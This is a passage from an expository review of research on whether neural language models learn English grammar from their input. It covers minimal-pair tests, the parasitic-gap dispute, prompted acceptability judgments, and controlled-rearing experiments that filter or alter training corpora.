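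Xuân-Nga Kam and colleagues then found that the model had passed this test of phrase structure because of a coincidence in English vocabulary. The correct question contains the word pair "who is", which is frequent in speech to children largely because adults ask things like "Who is that?" In that question "who" is a question word, but in "the man who is tall" it is a relative pronoun, which happens to look the same in English. When Kam and colleagues marked the two kinds of "who" as different words, the model lost most of its advantage. It also did badly on related questions where the coincidence could not help.

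BLiMP has a similar weakness because its makers did not control for how often short sequences of words occur. Héctor Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found in 2023 that a simple n-gram model did fairly well on some of BLiMP's sets, though not as well as a neural network. A high score on those sets is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the rule. The network could be using the same cues as the n-gram model, though the results do not show that it is. Hu and colleagues add that badly matched pairs can make a network look worse than it is, and they give as an example some of the pairs that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues used.

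One remedy is to remove familiar word combinations. Kristina Gulordava and colleagues did this in 2018 by replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives of real sentences with others of the same part of speech. The resulting sentences are grammatical but meaningless, like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so a network can't rely much on meaning or on having seen the words together to get their agreement right.

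### The dispute over gaps

In 2023, Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy used crossed factors to test a more intricate part of grammar. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "who" belongs in the empty position after "with". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position the gap, and they call the link between the two a filler-gap dependency. In simple sentences, a filler needs a gap and a gap needs a filler:

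| | Gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | I know who you talked with yesterday. | *I know who you talked with Mary yesterday. |
| No filler | *I know that you talked with yesterday. | I know that you talked with Mary yesterday. |

(The asterisks mark unacceptable sentences.) After "with", the word "yesterday" reveals a gap and "Mary" fills the position. The experimenter subtracts the surprisal of "yesterday" from that of "Mary":

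Δ = surprisal(Mary) − surprisal(yesterday).

A higher Δ means the network assigns a higher probability to a gap relative to no gap. The experimenter calculates Δ once after "I know who" and once after "I know that", and the network succeeds if the first value is higher than the second. This comparison is a difference-in-differences, so if "Mary" is more likely than "yesterday" regardless of the filler, that affects both values equally and cancels out.

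The same measure can test whether a network has learned about islands, which are parts of a sentence that a filler-gap dependency normally cannot reach into. For example, English speakers don't say "I know who the question whether jumped surprised Mary yesterday", with a gap before "jumped". If the network has learned this restriction, a filler should no longer make a gap more probable inside an island. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy found this pattern for a range of islands and concluded that a learner without innate grammar could acquire filler-gap dependencies from text. One of their networks, an LSTM, was trained on Wikipedia text with roughly as many words as a child hears in eight years.

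Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, confirmed the success on simple cases but disputed the conclusion. They turned to sentences in which one gap makes another acceptable. In "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", the first gap, after "to", is inside a clause's subject, which is an island. The second gap, after "annoy", makes the first acceptable. Filling the second gap makes the sentence unacceptable, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon". Linguists call the first gap parasitic because it depends on the second. Ross's rule about "and", which Katzir had already tried on GPT-4, produces a similar contrast. "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is acceptable, but adding "you" after "annoy" makes it unacceptable. Linguists call the acceptable version across-the-board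 movement because both halves contain a gap.

Lan and colleagues generated 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement, and used them to test seven networks. Two had trained on CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of speech to and by children, with the equivalent of about ten months of a child's input. Two had trained on Wikipedia, with the equivalent of about eight years. The other three, GPT-2, GPT-3 and the open model GPT-J, had trained on input that would take a person between 730 and more than 36,000 years to hear.

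At first they compared only the sentences with a filler and counted any preference for the correct continuation as a success. GPT-3 did best, scoring 40.9 percent on parasitic gaps and 71.6 percent on across-the-board movement. No other network scored above 18.1 percent on parasitic gaps or 30.1 percent on across-the-board movement.

These scores are hard to interpret because the test compares "annoy soon" with "annoy you", and the second is more likely in almost any text, whatever the network has learned about gaps. To correct for this, Lan and colleagues repeated the test with the difference-in-differences measure. Almost all the networks improved, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J scored convincingly. GPT-2 stayed below 80 percent, and the networks trained on more realistic amounts of text did much worse.

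Had the training text contained too little evidence, or were the networks poor learners? To find out, Lan and colleagues added 200 sentences made from templates to the Wikipedia text and retrained one of the transformers on it. They used sentence structures slightly different from those in the test. The retrained network improved on both measures:

| | Correct continuation preferred: before | After | Difference-in-differences: before | After |
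|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps | 1.3% | 5.3% | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board movement | 13.7% | 35.8% | 56.7% | 97.2% |

They tentatively concluded that the original text had been too poor and that the argument from the poverty of the stimulus holds for this part of grammar. They also defended using imperfect networks in this way, because any biases that engineers' choices favor are more likely to help networks learn such patterns than to hinder them.

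Guessing would score about 50 percent, so the network's 14.4 percent means that the filler usually made the second gap less expected. The network may instead have learned a simpler rule, that each filler has one gap, which is a real but incomplete generalization about English. Under that rule, the filler would already have its gap by the time the network reached "annoy".

The retraining result is weaker evidence about the input than it may seem, because the added sentences resembled the test sentences. One added sentence was "I know who John's friendship with will annoy soon", and the test sentences also began with "I know who John" and often ended in "soon". Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a network could succeed on their measure by linking "who" with "soon" and "that" with "you" anywhere in a sentence, again without learning the rule. If the network did learn the rule, it needed very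 few direct examples, and the argument depends on how many such examples children hear. Linguists had already failed to settle that number for yes/no questions in 2002.

Later work has not resolved the dispute. In 2025, Lars Johnsen asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rate sentences and found that both reliably told good parasitic gaps from bad ones. This fits the high scores of the largest models in the earlier tests, but these models had far more input than a child, probably including linguistics textbooks that discuss parasitic gaps. Bazin and colleagues re-examined the networks trained on CHILDES and found them hardly better than chance. They conclude that such networks have not refuted the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, but also that the networks' failures do not prove that learners need universal grammar.

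Lan and colleagues argue only that a learner with no relevant bias would not arrive at the human pattern. Even if they are right, the bias that children need may not be specific to language, a question they set aside.

### Asking a model for its judgment

Linguists usually test what people know about grammar by asking them whether a sentence sounds acceptable. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada tested three language models in the same way. They reported low accuracy, answers that changed when they repeated a question, and a bias towards "yes".

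Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in the same year that prompting is no substitute for measuring probabilities. To answer "Is this sentence grammatical?", a model must have learned what "grammatical" means and must report its judgment accurately. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model, yet it could not answer the question. In 2024, Hu and others compared the probabilities that models assigned to the sentences in minimal pairs and found that the results matched human judgments on key constructions.

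Leivada and colleagues replied that this applied a more lenient standard to machines, since people had judged sentences one at a time while the models only had to rank two. Hu and colleagues answered that a fair test must suit whoever takes it. The objection from Leivada and colleagues still matters for how closely networks resemble people, because the ability to judge a single sentence is part of what linguists want to explain. It matters less for whether a network has picked up a regularity from its text, since a consistent preference in well-controlled pairs is evidence that it has, regardless of how it responds to questions.

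The companies behind many of the strongest models reveal few or none of the models' probabilities, so outsiders have to ask for judgments or examine what the models write. Ármannsson, Ingimundarson and Sigurðsson (2025), in *An Icelandic Linguistic Benchmark for Large Language Models*, therefore tested models by prompting them with 1,160 items written by hand. For the yes/no items, they also asked whether the sentence was incorrect, so that a model biased toward "yes" would gain no advantage. They tested 13 models, most of them in October 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 77 percent.

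One pattern of gender agreement proved especially hard for models. In the Icelandic for "María is a good driver", the adjective "good" must be masculine to agree with the noun for "driver", even though María is a woman. Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson, in *Linguistics Should Not Stop Worrying About Languages Other Than English*, report that models often preferred the feminine adjective that matches María. In this study, the best model reached 57 percent, while native speakers were almost unanimous. The pattern is not rare or subtle, and a search of a large Icelandic corpus turned up no exceptions. By comparison, English speakers make quite a few mistakes with the verb after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet".

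The benchmark also had the models translate English sentences of the same kind into Icelandic, which requires no explicit judgment about grammar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the agreement right in 68 percent of them and GPT-4o in 64 percent. Defenders of probability measurements could blame the poor result on the judgment task on its prompts, and translating from English may have made the second task harder. Still, the two results together suggest that these models had not mastered the rule. They don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

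Prompted judgments in English have become more dependable. Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, asked models to choose between the two sentences in each of 150 minimal pairs from a linguistics journal. The models came close to human judgments, and rewording the prompt made little difference. They did better on word forms and agreement than on phenomena that depend more on meaning. Choosing between two sentences also avoids the bias towards "yes" that Dentella and colleagues had found.

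Another drawback of asking a chatbot is that its answer may reflect later training as well as the text from which it learned the language, and only the text matters for questions about learning. After learning to predict text, a chatbot is trained further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Jumelet and colleagues found that models acquire their grammatical ability during the initial training and that the further training can reduce it.

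### From performance to competence

Linguists distinguish between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. People in a hurry sometimes say "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", making the verb agree with the nearby noun "cabinet" instead of the subject "keys". They make this mistake less often when they have more time, so linguists do not conclude that they lack the agreement rule.

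Lan and colleagues argue that networks do not get distracted or run short of time as people do, so if a network gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", its knowledge must be faulty. That goes a little too far, because the network's task is to predict what people write, including their mistakes. A perfect predictor would give "is" some probability, depending on how often writers make the mistake. It should still give "are" more, unless writers use "is" more often.

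Linguists can't observe competence directly in people either. According to Futrell and Mahowald, human judgments of grammaticality also vary with word frequency, sentence length, memory and plausibility. Linguists collect many judgments and look for the grammar that best explains them, and Futrell and Mahowald see no reason the same procedure would fail for a network. If a network's preferences follow a rule across unfamiliar words, long distances and related constructions, the hypothesis that it has learned the rule explains more than a list of its correct answers.

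Critics such as Jordan Kodner and Nitish Gupta point out that good scores on minimal pairs do not guarantee that a network represents sentences as people do. Two systems can make the same choices for different reasons, so some researchers also examine networks' internal states. When linguists lack data on a person, they can sometimes infer it from what they know about other speakers. For example, an English speaker who handles "I know who you talked with yesterday" almost certainly knows Ross's rule about "and" too. Researchers cannot make this inference about a network, so they have to test each ability separately.

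## Controlled rearing, or training networks on chosen input

Controlled rearing means training a learner from scratch on input the experimenter has chosen, to see what that input causes it to learn. A network's probabilities may show that it has learned a rule, but they do not show which sentences it learned the rule from, and outsiders do not know what text most commercial models were trained on. Researchers can address this by training their own networks, as Lan and colleagues did when they added 200 sentences to a network's training text and trained it again.

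Biologists use the same term for raising animals in surroundings that they control completely. Chicks suit this kind of work, according to *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021), because from the day they hatch they can move about, live without parental care and be kept in a controlled chamber. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, describe an experiment in which each chick spent its first week with a single virtual object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, one wall of the chamber showed this object and the opposite wall showed an unfamiliar one. The chicks spent more time with the object they knew in 79 percent of trials when they saw it from the usual side and in 69 percent when they saw it from new angles, compared with the 50 percent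 expected by chance. Because the chicks had seen no other object before the tests, the researchers could conclude that a chick can learn to recognize an object from seeing only that object.

Nobody could raise a child this way, so linguists raise networks.

### Separating causes that occur together

English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but reject the passive version, "One hour was lasted by the meeting". They accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", which few of them will have heard, so they can't be rejecting sentences simply because they have never heard them. Innate grammar probably isn't the whole explanation, because the verbs that can't be made passive differ between languages. Kinyarwanda, for example, allows "have" to be passive.

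Linguists have two main hypotheses about how people learn which verbs have no passive. According to the entrenchment hypothesis, a learner who often hears a verb in the active and never in the passive concludes that it has no passive. According to the affectedness hypothesis, the passive suits verbs whose object undergoes some change. The verb in "The meeting lasted an hour" does not fit, because the meeting does not change the hour.

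Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, tested GPT-2 on verbs that resist the passive. Its preferences were close to people's, and verbs that were rarer in the passive also tended to be less acceptable in it. That fits entrenchment, but also affectedness, because verbs whose objects do not change seldom occur in the passive. Testing a finished model therefore cannot separate the two explanations.

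Leong and Linzen (2024) then trained networks of their own in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*. They began with a network trained on 100 million words of English, whose judgments of 28 verbs correlated with people's at 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. They then altered the corpus. In one version, a verb that readily forms a passive appeared in the passive much less often. In another, a verb without a passive appeared with the subjects and objects of a verb that has one, as if it described a change. They also added an invented verb that occurred only in the active, and varied how often it occurred and in what contexts. Entrenchment and affectedness each had an independent effect. Neither accounted for the whole gap between ordinary verbs and exceptions, so the corpus probably contains further clues.

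All such experiments rest on the same inference. Researchers train one network on a corpus and a matched network on the corpus without some piece of evidence, E. They give both the same test and calculate

effect of E = accuracy with E − accuracy without E.

If the two networks have the same design, training procedure and amount of text, only the missing evidence or chance can explain a difference between them. The conclusion applies only to networks of that design, since another design might have made better use of the remaining sentences.

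### "A beautiful five days"

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, applied this method to a construction that departs from two usual patterns of English. In "a beautiful five days", the article "a" goes with a plural noun, and the adjective comes before the number instead of after it. They used BabyLM, a 100-million-word collection of text meant to be realistic in size for a human learner. A search program found the construction 2,448 times, in about 0.02 percent of the utterances.

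They trained some networks on the whole corpus and others on a version without those 2,448 utterances, repeating other utterances in the reduced version to keep the amount of text equal. They tested the networks on 2,027 examples of the construction that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. Each example came with four damaged versions, one with the adjective and number swapped ("a five beautiful days") and three that lacked the article, the adjective or the number. A network passed an example only if it scored the intact version above all four damaged ones.

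The score had to allow for the fact that removing text changes how common individual words are. For a phrase of n tokens, it was

score = (1/n) × log [P(phrase | preceding words) / P₀(phrase)],

where P is the network's probability and P₀ is the probability the phrase would have if its words turned up independently, each at its usual rate in that corpus. A high score means that the network finds the phrase more likely than its words alone would suggest.

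Networks trained on the whole corpus passed about 70 percent of the items, and those trained without the construction passed 47 percent. A network that ranked the five versions at random would put the intact one first 20 percent of the time. That is a fairer baseline than Misra and Mahowald's 6.25 percent, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. Even 47 percent is well above 20 percent, and two-word and four-word n-gram models passed no items.

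A further comparison makes it less likely that networks learn just any odd phrase this easily. Misra and Mahowald replaced every example of the construction with a word order that English does not allow, as in "five beautiful a days", and tested the resulting networks on that order in the same way. These networks passed 37 percent of the items. Networks that had seen no examples of the real construction did better on it than these networks did on the false one after more than two thousand examples, presumably because the rest of English supports the real one.

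To find out where the support came from, they removed other material along with the construction itself. Removing all 15,781 phrases such as "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, although these look like an obvious source. Removing phrases that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time", made the construction considerably less likely. So did cutting text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" and "an", where adjectives are normally about fifteen times as common. Removing an equally large random portion of the corpus had less effect. The cut that balanced adjectives and numbers also strongly affected a simple four-word model, so its effect may have little to do with grammar. Removing "a few days" and similar phrases hardly affected the simple model.

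These later results concern only the intact phrase's score, not its lead over the damaged versions, so they are less direct evidence of what the networks knew about the construction. Still, the main result contradicts an assumption that Pullum and Scholz had called "indispensability", because it shows that a learner can learn much of this construction without direct evidence. Misra and Mahowald add that this does not settle which theory of grammar is right, since linguists in Chomsky's tradition also derive rare structures from common ones.

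### Reversing the evidence

Researchers can also replace evidence with its opposite. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, did this with datives, sentences about giving and similar events that English speakers can word in two ways, such as "She gave the dog a bone" and "She gave a bone to the dog". People tend to choose the version that puts the shorter phrase first. They might have learned this from datives themselves, or from English as a whole, where shorter phrases also tend to come first.

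Yao and colleagues trained networks on 88 million words in which they had controlled the datives. They measured how strongly a network's preference for the "gave the dog a bone" form correlated with the length of the recipient relative to the thing given. A negative correlation means a preference for putting the shorter phrase first.

| What the network met in training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Datives as people had used them | −0.43 |
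| Every dative in both versions | −0.33 |
| No datives | −0.24 |
| No datives or similar constructions | −0.22 |
| Every dative in the opposite version | 0.03 |

Removing datives from the training data weakened the preference by almost half. Even when every dative in the data went against the preference, the networks ended up roughly neutral, which suggests that they were also learning the normal English preference from other sentences.

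To test that explanation, Yao and colleagues rearranged the phrases in every sentence of the corpus without datives. Networks trained on short-before-long sentences preferred short-first datives. The preference weakened as the corpora put longer phrases earlier, and in the most extreme version it became a slight preference for long-first datives. Poor learning in general does not explain this pattern, because networks trained on a long-before-short corpus predicted their own kind of text better than networks trained on a randomly ordered one did, yet showed less of the short-first preference.

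### Filtering on a larger scale

A result for one construction might not hold for others. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) wrote fifteen filters for English Wikipedia, each targeting a grammatical pattern that BLiMP tests. One filter removed every sentence whose subject contained a prepositional phrase. They then tested whether networks trained on the remaining text still preferred "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" to "A sketch of lights don't appear", having learned agreement only from subjects without such phrases. They trained five networks for each combination of two designs and sixteen corpora, 160 in all.

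On the tests that matched the filters, accuracy fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points for LSTMs and 4.6 for transformers. The two designs differed much more on some individual tests. When trained without prepositional phrases in subjects, LSTMs lost 23 points on the matching test and transformers lost 8. When trained without sentences in which words such as "ever" follow "only", as in "Only Bill would ever complain", LSTMs lost about 7 points and transformers lost 29. The same gap in the input can therefore affect one learner much more than another, and neither design was consistently less affected.

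The small average drop is less impressive than it looks, because filtering cannot remove an ability that a network would not have gained from the full corpus. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained transformers of the same design on the same unfiltered corpus. Those networks were right only 31 percent of the time on questions such as "Should I ever join?" and 55 percent on sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized". Some of the filters also left much of the direct evidence in place. The passive filter removed only passives of the verbs used in the test, so many other passives remained in the training data.

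Patil and colleagues had shown that networks often manage without direct evidence, but not what they use instead. Dai and colleagues looked for the answer without deciding beforehand what it should be. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a network's behavior would change if one training sentence were given slightly more weight. Every training sentence pushes the network's adjustable numbers in some direction. Roughly, a sentence has high influence if it pushes them in a direction that would improve the network's choices on a set of minimal pairs.

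For each of the fifteen phenomena, they ranked all 2.4 million sentences in this way, discarded those that the filter counted as direct evidence, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. Then they trained new networks without those 60,000 sentences. For every phenomenon and in all five sets of networks, accuracy fell further than when they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12.

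Many of the influential sentences had a structure related to the one in the test. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" supports the choice of "themselves" over "itself" in a longer sentence whose subject contains a relative clause. Where Dai and colleagues could measure such partial matches, they typically found several times as many in the influential sentences as in random ones. However, the largest losses were mostly in phenomena that the networks had barely learned. In those cases, removing the sentences may only have changed how the networks responded to the wording of BLiMP's templates.

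### Leaks, side effects and luck

An experiment meant to remove all direct evidence may leave some behind, because filters miss cases. Yao and colleagues read 4,000 utterances that their program had classed as free of datives and found one dative, "they gave the poor professor divers and sundry medicines", where "divers" is an old spelling of "diverse". From this they estimated that about 2,250 datives remained among nine million utterances, and they added the same number of reversed datives to cancel them out. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single example. If 9,000 datives had remained, a sample of 4,000 utterances would still have contained one or none about one time in eleven.

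Misra and Mahowald tested whether networks could have learned the construction from examples that their search had missed. They assumed it had missed 300 phrases like "a beautiful five days", which was more than they thought likely. In the full corpus, they then changed 300 of the 2,448 real examples to an impossible word order and left the rest unchanged. If 300 stray examples were enough for a network to learn a construction, the networks should have become better at the impossible one, but they hardly improved. The check is persuasive but imperfect, because networks may learn more from a stray example of a real construction when the rest of the language supports it.

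Leaks are a particular danger for the influence method. Direct evidence tends to be influential, so any that gets past a filter is likely to rank near the top and be mistaken for indirect evidence. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand, but they expect few leaks because the filters they borrowed from Patil and colleagues tend to remove too much rather than too little.

Removing sentences also changes the text that remains. Patil and colleagues gave all their networks the same number of sentences, but the number of words still differed by up to 4.2 percent because some filters mostly removed long sentences. Yang and colleagues found that, in the corpora they filtered for PoSH-Bench, removing many ordinary questions increased the share of questions with "wanna" among those left, and that removing complex questions may have made the corpus simpler and so easier to learn from. A network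 trained on filtered text can therefore do better or worse for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence. Removing a random portion of equal size controls for the loss of text, but not for changes in the make-up of what remains.

Artificial languages allow tighter control of the input. In *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) invented a language with word classes A, B, M and N. M words occurred near the pattern B-A-A, and N words near the pattern A-B-A. Each pattern contains two A's and one B, so a learner that only counted neighboring words could not tell M from N. A control language was identical except that every B-A-A became A-B-A. A network trained on the first language came to represent M and N as separate groups after 39,200 training steps, while one trained on the control language had not separated them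 after 1.5 million.

That contrast appears to rest on one network for each language, so it could be due to chance. Networks trained on identical text can turn out differently because training starts from random numbers. Dai and colleagues compared their five unfiltered networks with the five that Patil and colleagues had trained in almost the same way on the same text. On one phenomenon the two averages differed by 3.7 points, not far below the 4.6 points that transformers had lost on average through filtering. Training several networks helps, but only if there are enough of them. If removing some evidence has no effect, each filtered network is as likely to do better as worse than its unfiltered partner. The filtered network will then do worse in all five of five pairs one time in 32, and in all three of three pairs one time in eight.

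Misra and Mahowald trained three networks for each corpus, as did Yao and colleagues. Three are probably enough to trust a fall from 70 to 47 percent, but too few to interpret the difference between −0.24 and −0.22 in the dative results, especially as each of those correlations comes from a single network, the best of the three trained on that corpus.

### Input that would be enough, and input that children use

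A well-run experiment can show that some property of the input is enough for a network to learn a rule, but not that children use the same property, as recent work on agreement illustrates. A learner of English has to discover that a verb agrees with its subject and not with the nearest noun before it, though most sentences fit both rules. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, suggest that familiar word pairs could help. A learner who has noticed that dogs bark and couches do not could work out that in "the dog on the couch barks" the verb belongs with "dog", and could infer the general rule from many such cases.

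For this to work, the pairs must be neither too regular nor too varied. If each verb always appeared with the same subject, a learner could memorize the pairs without forming a rule. If all subjects were equally likely with every verb, the pairs would contain no information about which noun the verb belongs with.

Hobbs and McCoy trained small transformers on 12,000 artificial sentences at a time, such as "the singer by the dancer sings". All the nouns in a sentence were singular or all were plural, so no sentence favored one agreement rule over the other. They controlled the variety of subjects with a formula known as Zipf's law, in which the probability of a verb's r-th most common subject is

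P(r) = K / r^α,

where K makes the probabilities add up to 1. When α is 0, all the permitted subjects are equally likely. When α is 1.4, a verb with thirty possible subjects takes its favorite about 40 percent of the time and its second favorite about 15 percent.

In the hardest test, the subject and verb had never occurred together in training, and the sentence also contained other nouns of the wrong number. Averaged over ten training runs for each value of α, networks did poorly when α was very low or very high, and almost perfectly when it was about 1.4. Hobbs and McCoy then measured how varied the subjects of the 100 most frequent verbs were in adults' speech from the CHILDES transcripts. The best-fitting value of α was 1.43.

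The match is striking, but Hobbs and McCoy give it little weight because their artificial sentences are so unlike real speech. They tested no people, and point out that such simulations can show only which strategies could work, not which ones children use. Children and networks trained on child-directed speech both make the mistake of having the verb agree with a nearby noun, so favorable word pairs are evidently not enough to prevent these errors.

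Experiments with people can test such ideas on a small scale. Hobbs and McCoy cite studies by Rebecca Gómez and by Luca Onnis and colleagues, in which people learned artificial strings whose first element determined the third. They learned this link more easily when the middle element varied more, though this is a different kind of variety from the one in the simulations. Nobody can control what a child hears over several years, so the nearest substitute is to record it. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child, along with the recorded speech, and it learned to match some words to pictures of the things they name. This shows that those words could be learned from the recordings, but not how the child learned them.

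With chicks, researchers can give an animal and a network much the same experience. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the chicks' chamber in a video-game engine and trained image-recognition networks on images from a camera moving around inside it. Each network received 10,000 images of one object from one range of angles. The best networks recognized the object from new angles about as well as the chicks had. To read off a network's answers, however, the researchers had to train an extra layer on labeled images of both objects, help the chicks never had. The chicks had probably seen many more images than the networks, since at ten a second a chick takes in 864,000 in its first 24 hours of sight.

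## Whether networks generalize by sentence structure or by word order

Researchers have also used controlled rearing to study the yes/no questions at the center of the dispute. They train a network on sentences that fit both rules (moving the main auxiliary and moving the first auxiliary), then test it on sentences where the rules give different results. Since 2018, networks have followed word order in some cases and sentence structure in others, and researchers have learned as much from the reasons for this difference as from the results.

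### What young children do

Crain and Nakayama's 1987 experiment is still the standard of comparison. They tested children between three and five, whose questions fitted the main-auxiliary rule much better than the first-auxiliary rule. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues point out in *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) that the children also made many mistakes. A common one was to put the main auxiliary at the front without removing it from its old position, as in "Can the boy who has talked can read?" Children who made this mistake had still picked the right auxiliary. In 2008, Ambridge and colleagues found that children do occasionally make mistakes that fit the first-auxiliary rule.

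The experiment showed which rule children follow, but not how they arrive at it. Yedetore and colleagues cite an estimate that American children have heard between 10 and 33 million words by age three.

### Training on sentences that fit both rules

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, assumed for the sake of argument that Chomsky was right and children never hear a crucial question. They generated 120,000 sentences in a miniature English of 66 words. Each came with an instruction either to copy the sentence or to turn it into a question, and the researchers held back one combination for the test:

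| Example | Copy it | Turn it into a question |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move. | Training | Training |
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Training | Training |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Training | Test only |

In the first two sentences the main auxiliary is also the first one, so both rules give the same question. In the third, the main-auxiliary rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" The networks were trained to copy sentences of this kind because otherwise they might have learned that a subject cannot contain a relative clause.

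Even the best network design produced a whole test question correctly only 13 percent of the time, because the networks also dropped words and confused similar ones. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored just the first word of each question, using only sentences with two different auxiliaries. On this measure, a network scores 100 percent if it always moves the main auxiliary and 0 if it always moves the first one.

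They tested three kinds of recurrent network (the simple recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM), each with and without attention. Recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary of it. For each design and each of two versions of the language, they trained 100 networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values.

Only the GRU with attention strongly favored the main auxiliary. Without attention, the GRU chose the first auxiliary almost every time. Most LSTMs with attention also scored low, but one scored nearly 100 percent. A researcher who had trained only that one would have reported the opposite result.

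Networks of all six designs also chose the main auxiliary more often when the language they were trained on had subject-verb agreement, although agreement is only indirect evidence about questions. One version of the language used "do" and "does", which have to agree with the subject even when another noun stands in between. The other used auxiliaries such as "can" and "will", which are the same for singular and plural subjects.

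Scoring a network by the first word of its question can overstate how well it does. In 24 percent of their outputs, the GRUs with attention put the second (main) auxiliary at the front but deleted the first, turning "His newt who can giggle could swim" into "Could his newt who giggle could swim?" This counts as a success when only the first word is scored, although no hierarchical rule would produce it and Crain and Nakayama never observed a child doing it. These networks moved the main auxiliary to the front and deleted it from its old position in only 3 percent of outputs.

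### Networks built around phrase structure

A preference for the main auxiliary could also come from something peculiar to the question task. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) checked this in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* by adding a second task, changing past-tense sentences into the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "My zebra by the yaks swims", but a network that makes each verb agree with the most recent noun will produce "swim". The training sentences again fitted both rules, agreement with the subject and agreement with the most recent noun.

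They also built networks that combine words into phrases, and phrases into sentences, following a tree diagram that the researchers supply. The scores below are medians over 100 seeds, and they show how often each network followed the hierarchical rule:

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| GRU without attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with the attention used in 2018 | 78% | 0% |
| GRU without attention, brackets around the phrases in its input | 35% | 0% |
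| Tree network with correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree network with one uniform branching pattern | 5% | 7% |

The GRU with attention had no general bias toward hierarchy, since it generalized entirely by word order in the tense task. Only the tree network given correct trees generalized by the hierarchical rule in both tasks. Its bias was soft, because it learned the linear rules just as well when the training sentences required them.

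Details with no obvious connection to grammar had large effects. A GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, whereas an LSTM lets some of them grow without limit, which makes it easier to count words and so track their positions. When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's values, its median score on questions rose from 5 to 43 percent. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78 to 54 percent. Simple recurrent networks of a single design scored anywhere from 17 to 90 percent, depending on the random seed.

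McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning the hierarchical rule from text may require a learner that already works with phrase structure. They did not conclude that children are born knowing the correct phrase structure of sentences. A child might infer phrases from intonation or meaning before starting to form questions.

### Longer training and a different objective

Transformers at first seemed even less likely to generalize by sentence structure. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained ten transformers on the question task. Their median score was 0.03 percent, with almost no variation between seeds. The transformers also followed word-order rules when changing tense, placing "not" and working out whom "himself" refers to. Petty and Frank inferred that transformers do well on grammar tests mainly because of their very large training sets, not because of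 any helpful bias. Kharitonov and Chaabouni had found the opposite with their small set of examples.

Petty and Frank had stopped training, as is usual, once a network no longer improved on new sentences of the kind it was trained on. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, continued for 300,000 steps. Their transformers soon handled the ambiguous sentences perfectly, but their scores on the crucial questions kept rising long afterwards. The average rose from below 40 percent, when the usual practice would have ended training, to about 80 percent. Networks with an intermediate number of layers did best, while very shallow and very deep ones seldom learned the hierarchical rule.

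Murty and colleagues had also changed the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimize. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed this and compared five objectives. A statement about a walrus, the instruction to form a question and the question itself might make up 21 tokens, s₁ to s₂₁, with the question starting at the twelfth. Petty and Frank's objective counts only errors in the question:

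−[log P(s₁₂ | s₁, …, s₁₁) + … + log P(s₂₁ | s₁, …, s₂₀)].

A language model's objective counts errors in the statement as well, so the sum starts at s₁.

Transformers trained as language models scored 76 percent on English questions, averaged over five seeds, and also did well on German questions, passives and two agreement tasks. No other objective worked consistently across the tasks, although all the networks trained for about as long. The next-best results came from the same kind of network trained with an objective that ignored errors in the statement. At its best depth, this network averaged 60 percent on English questions, and with some settings it matched the language model on German questions and passives. GRUs also switched from the linear to the hierarchical rule when Ahuja and colleagues trained them as language models, so the effect is not limited to transformers.

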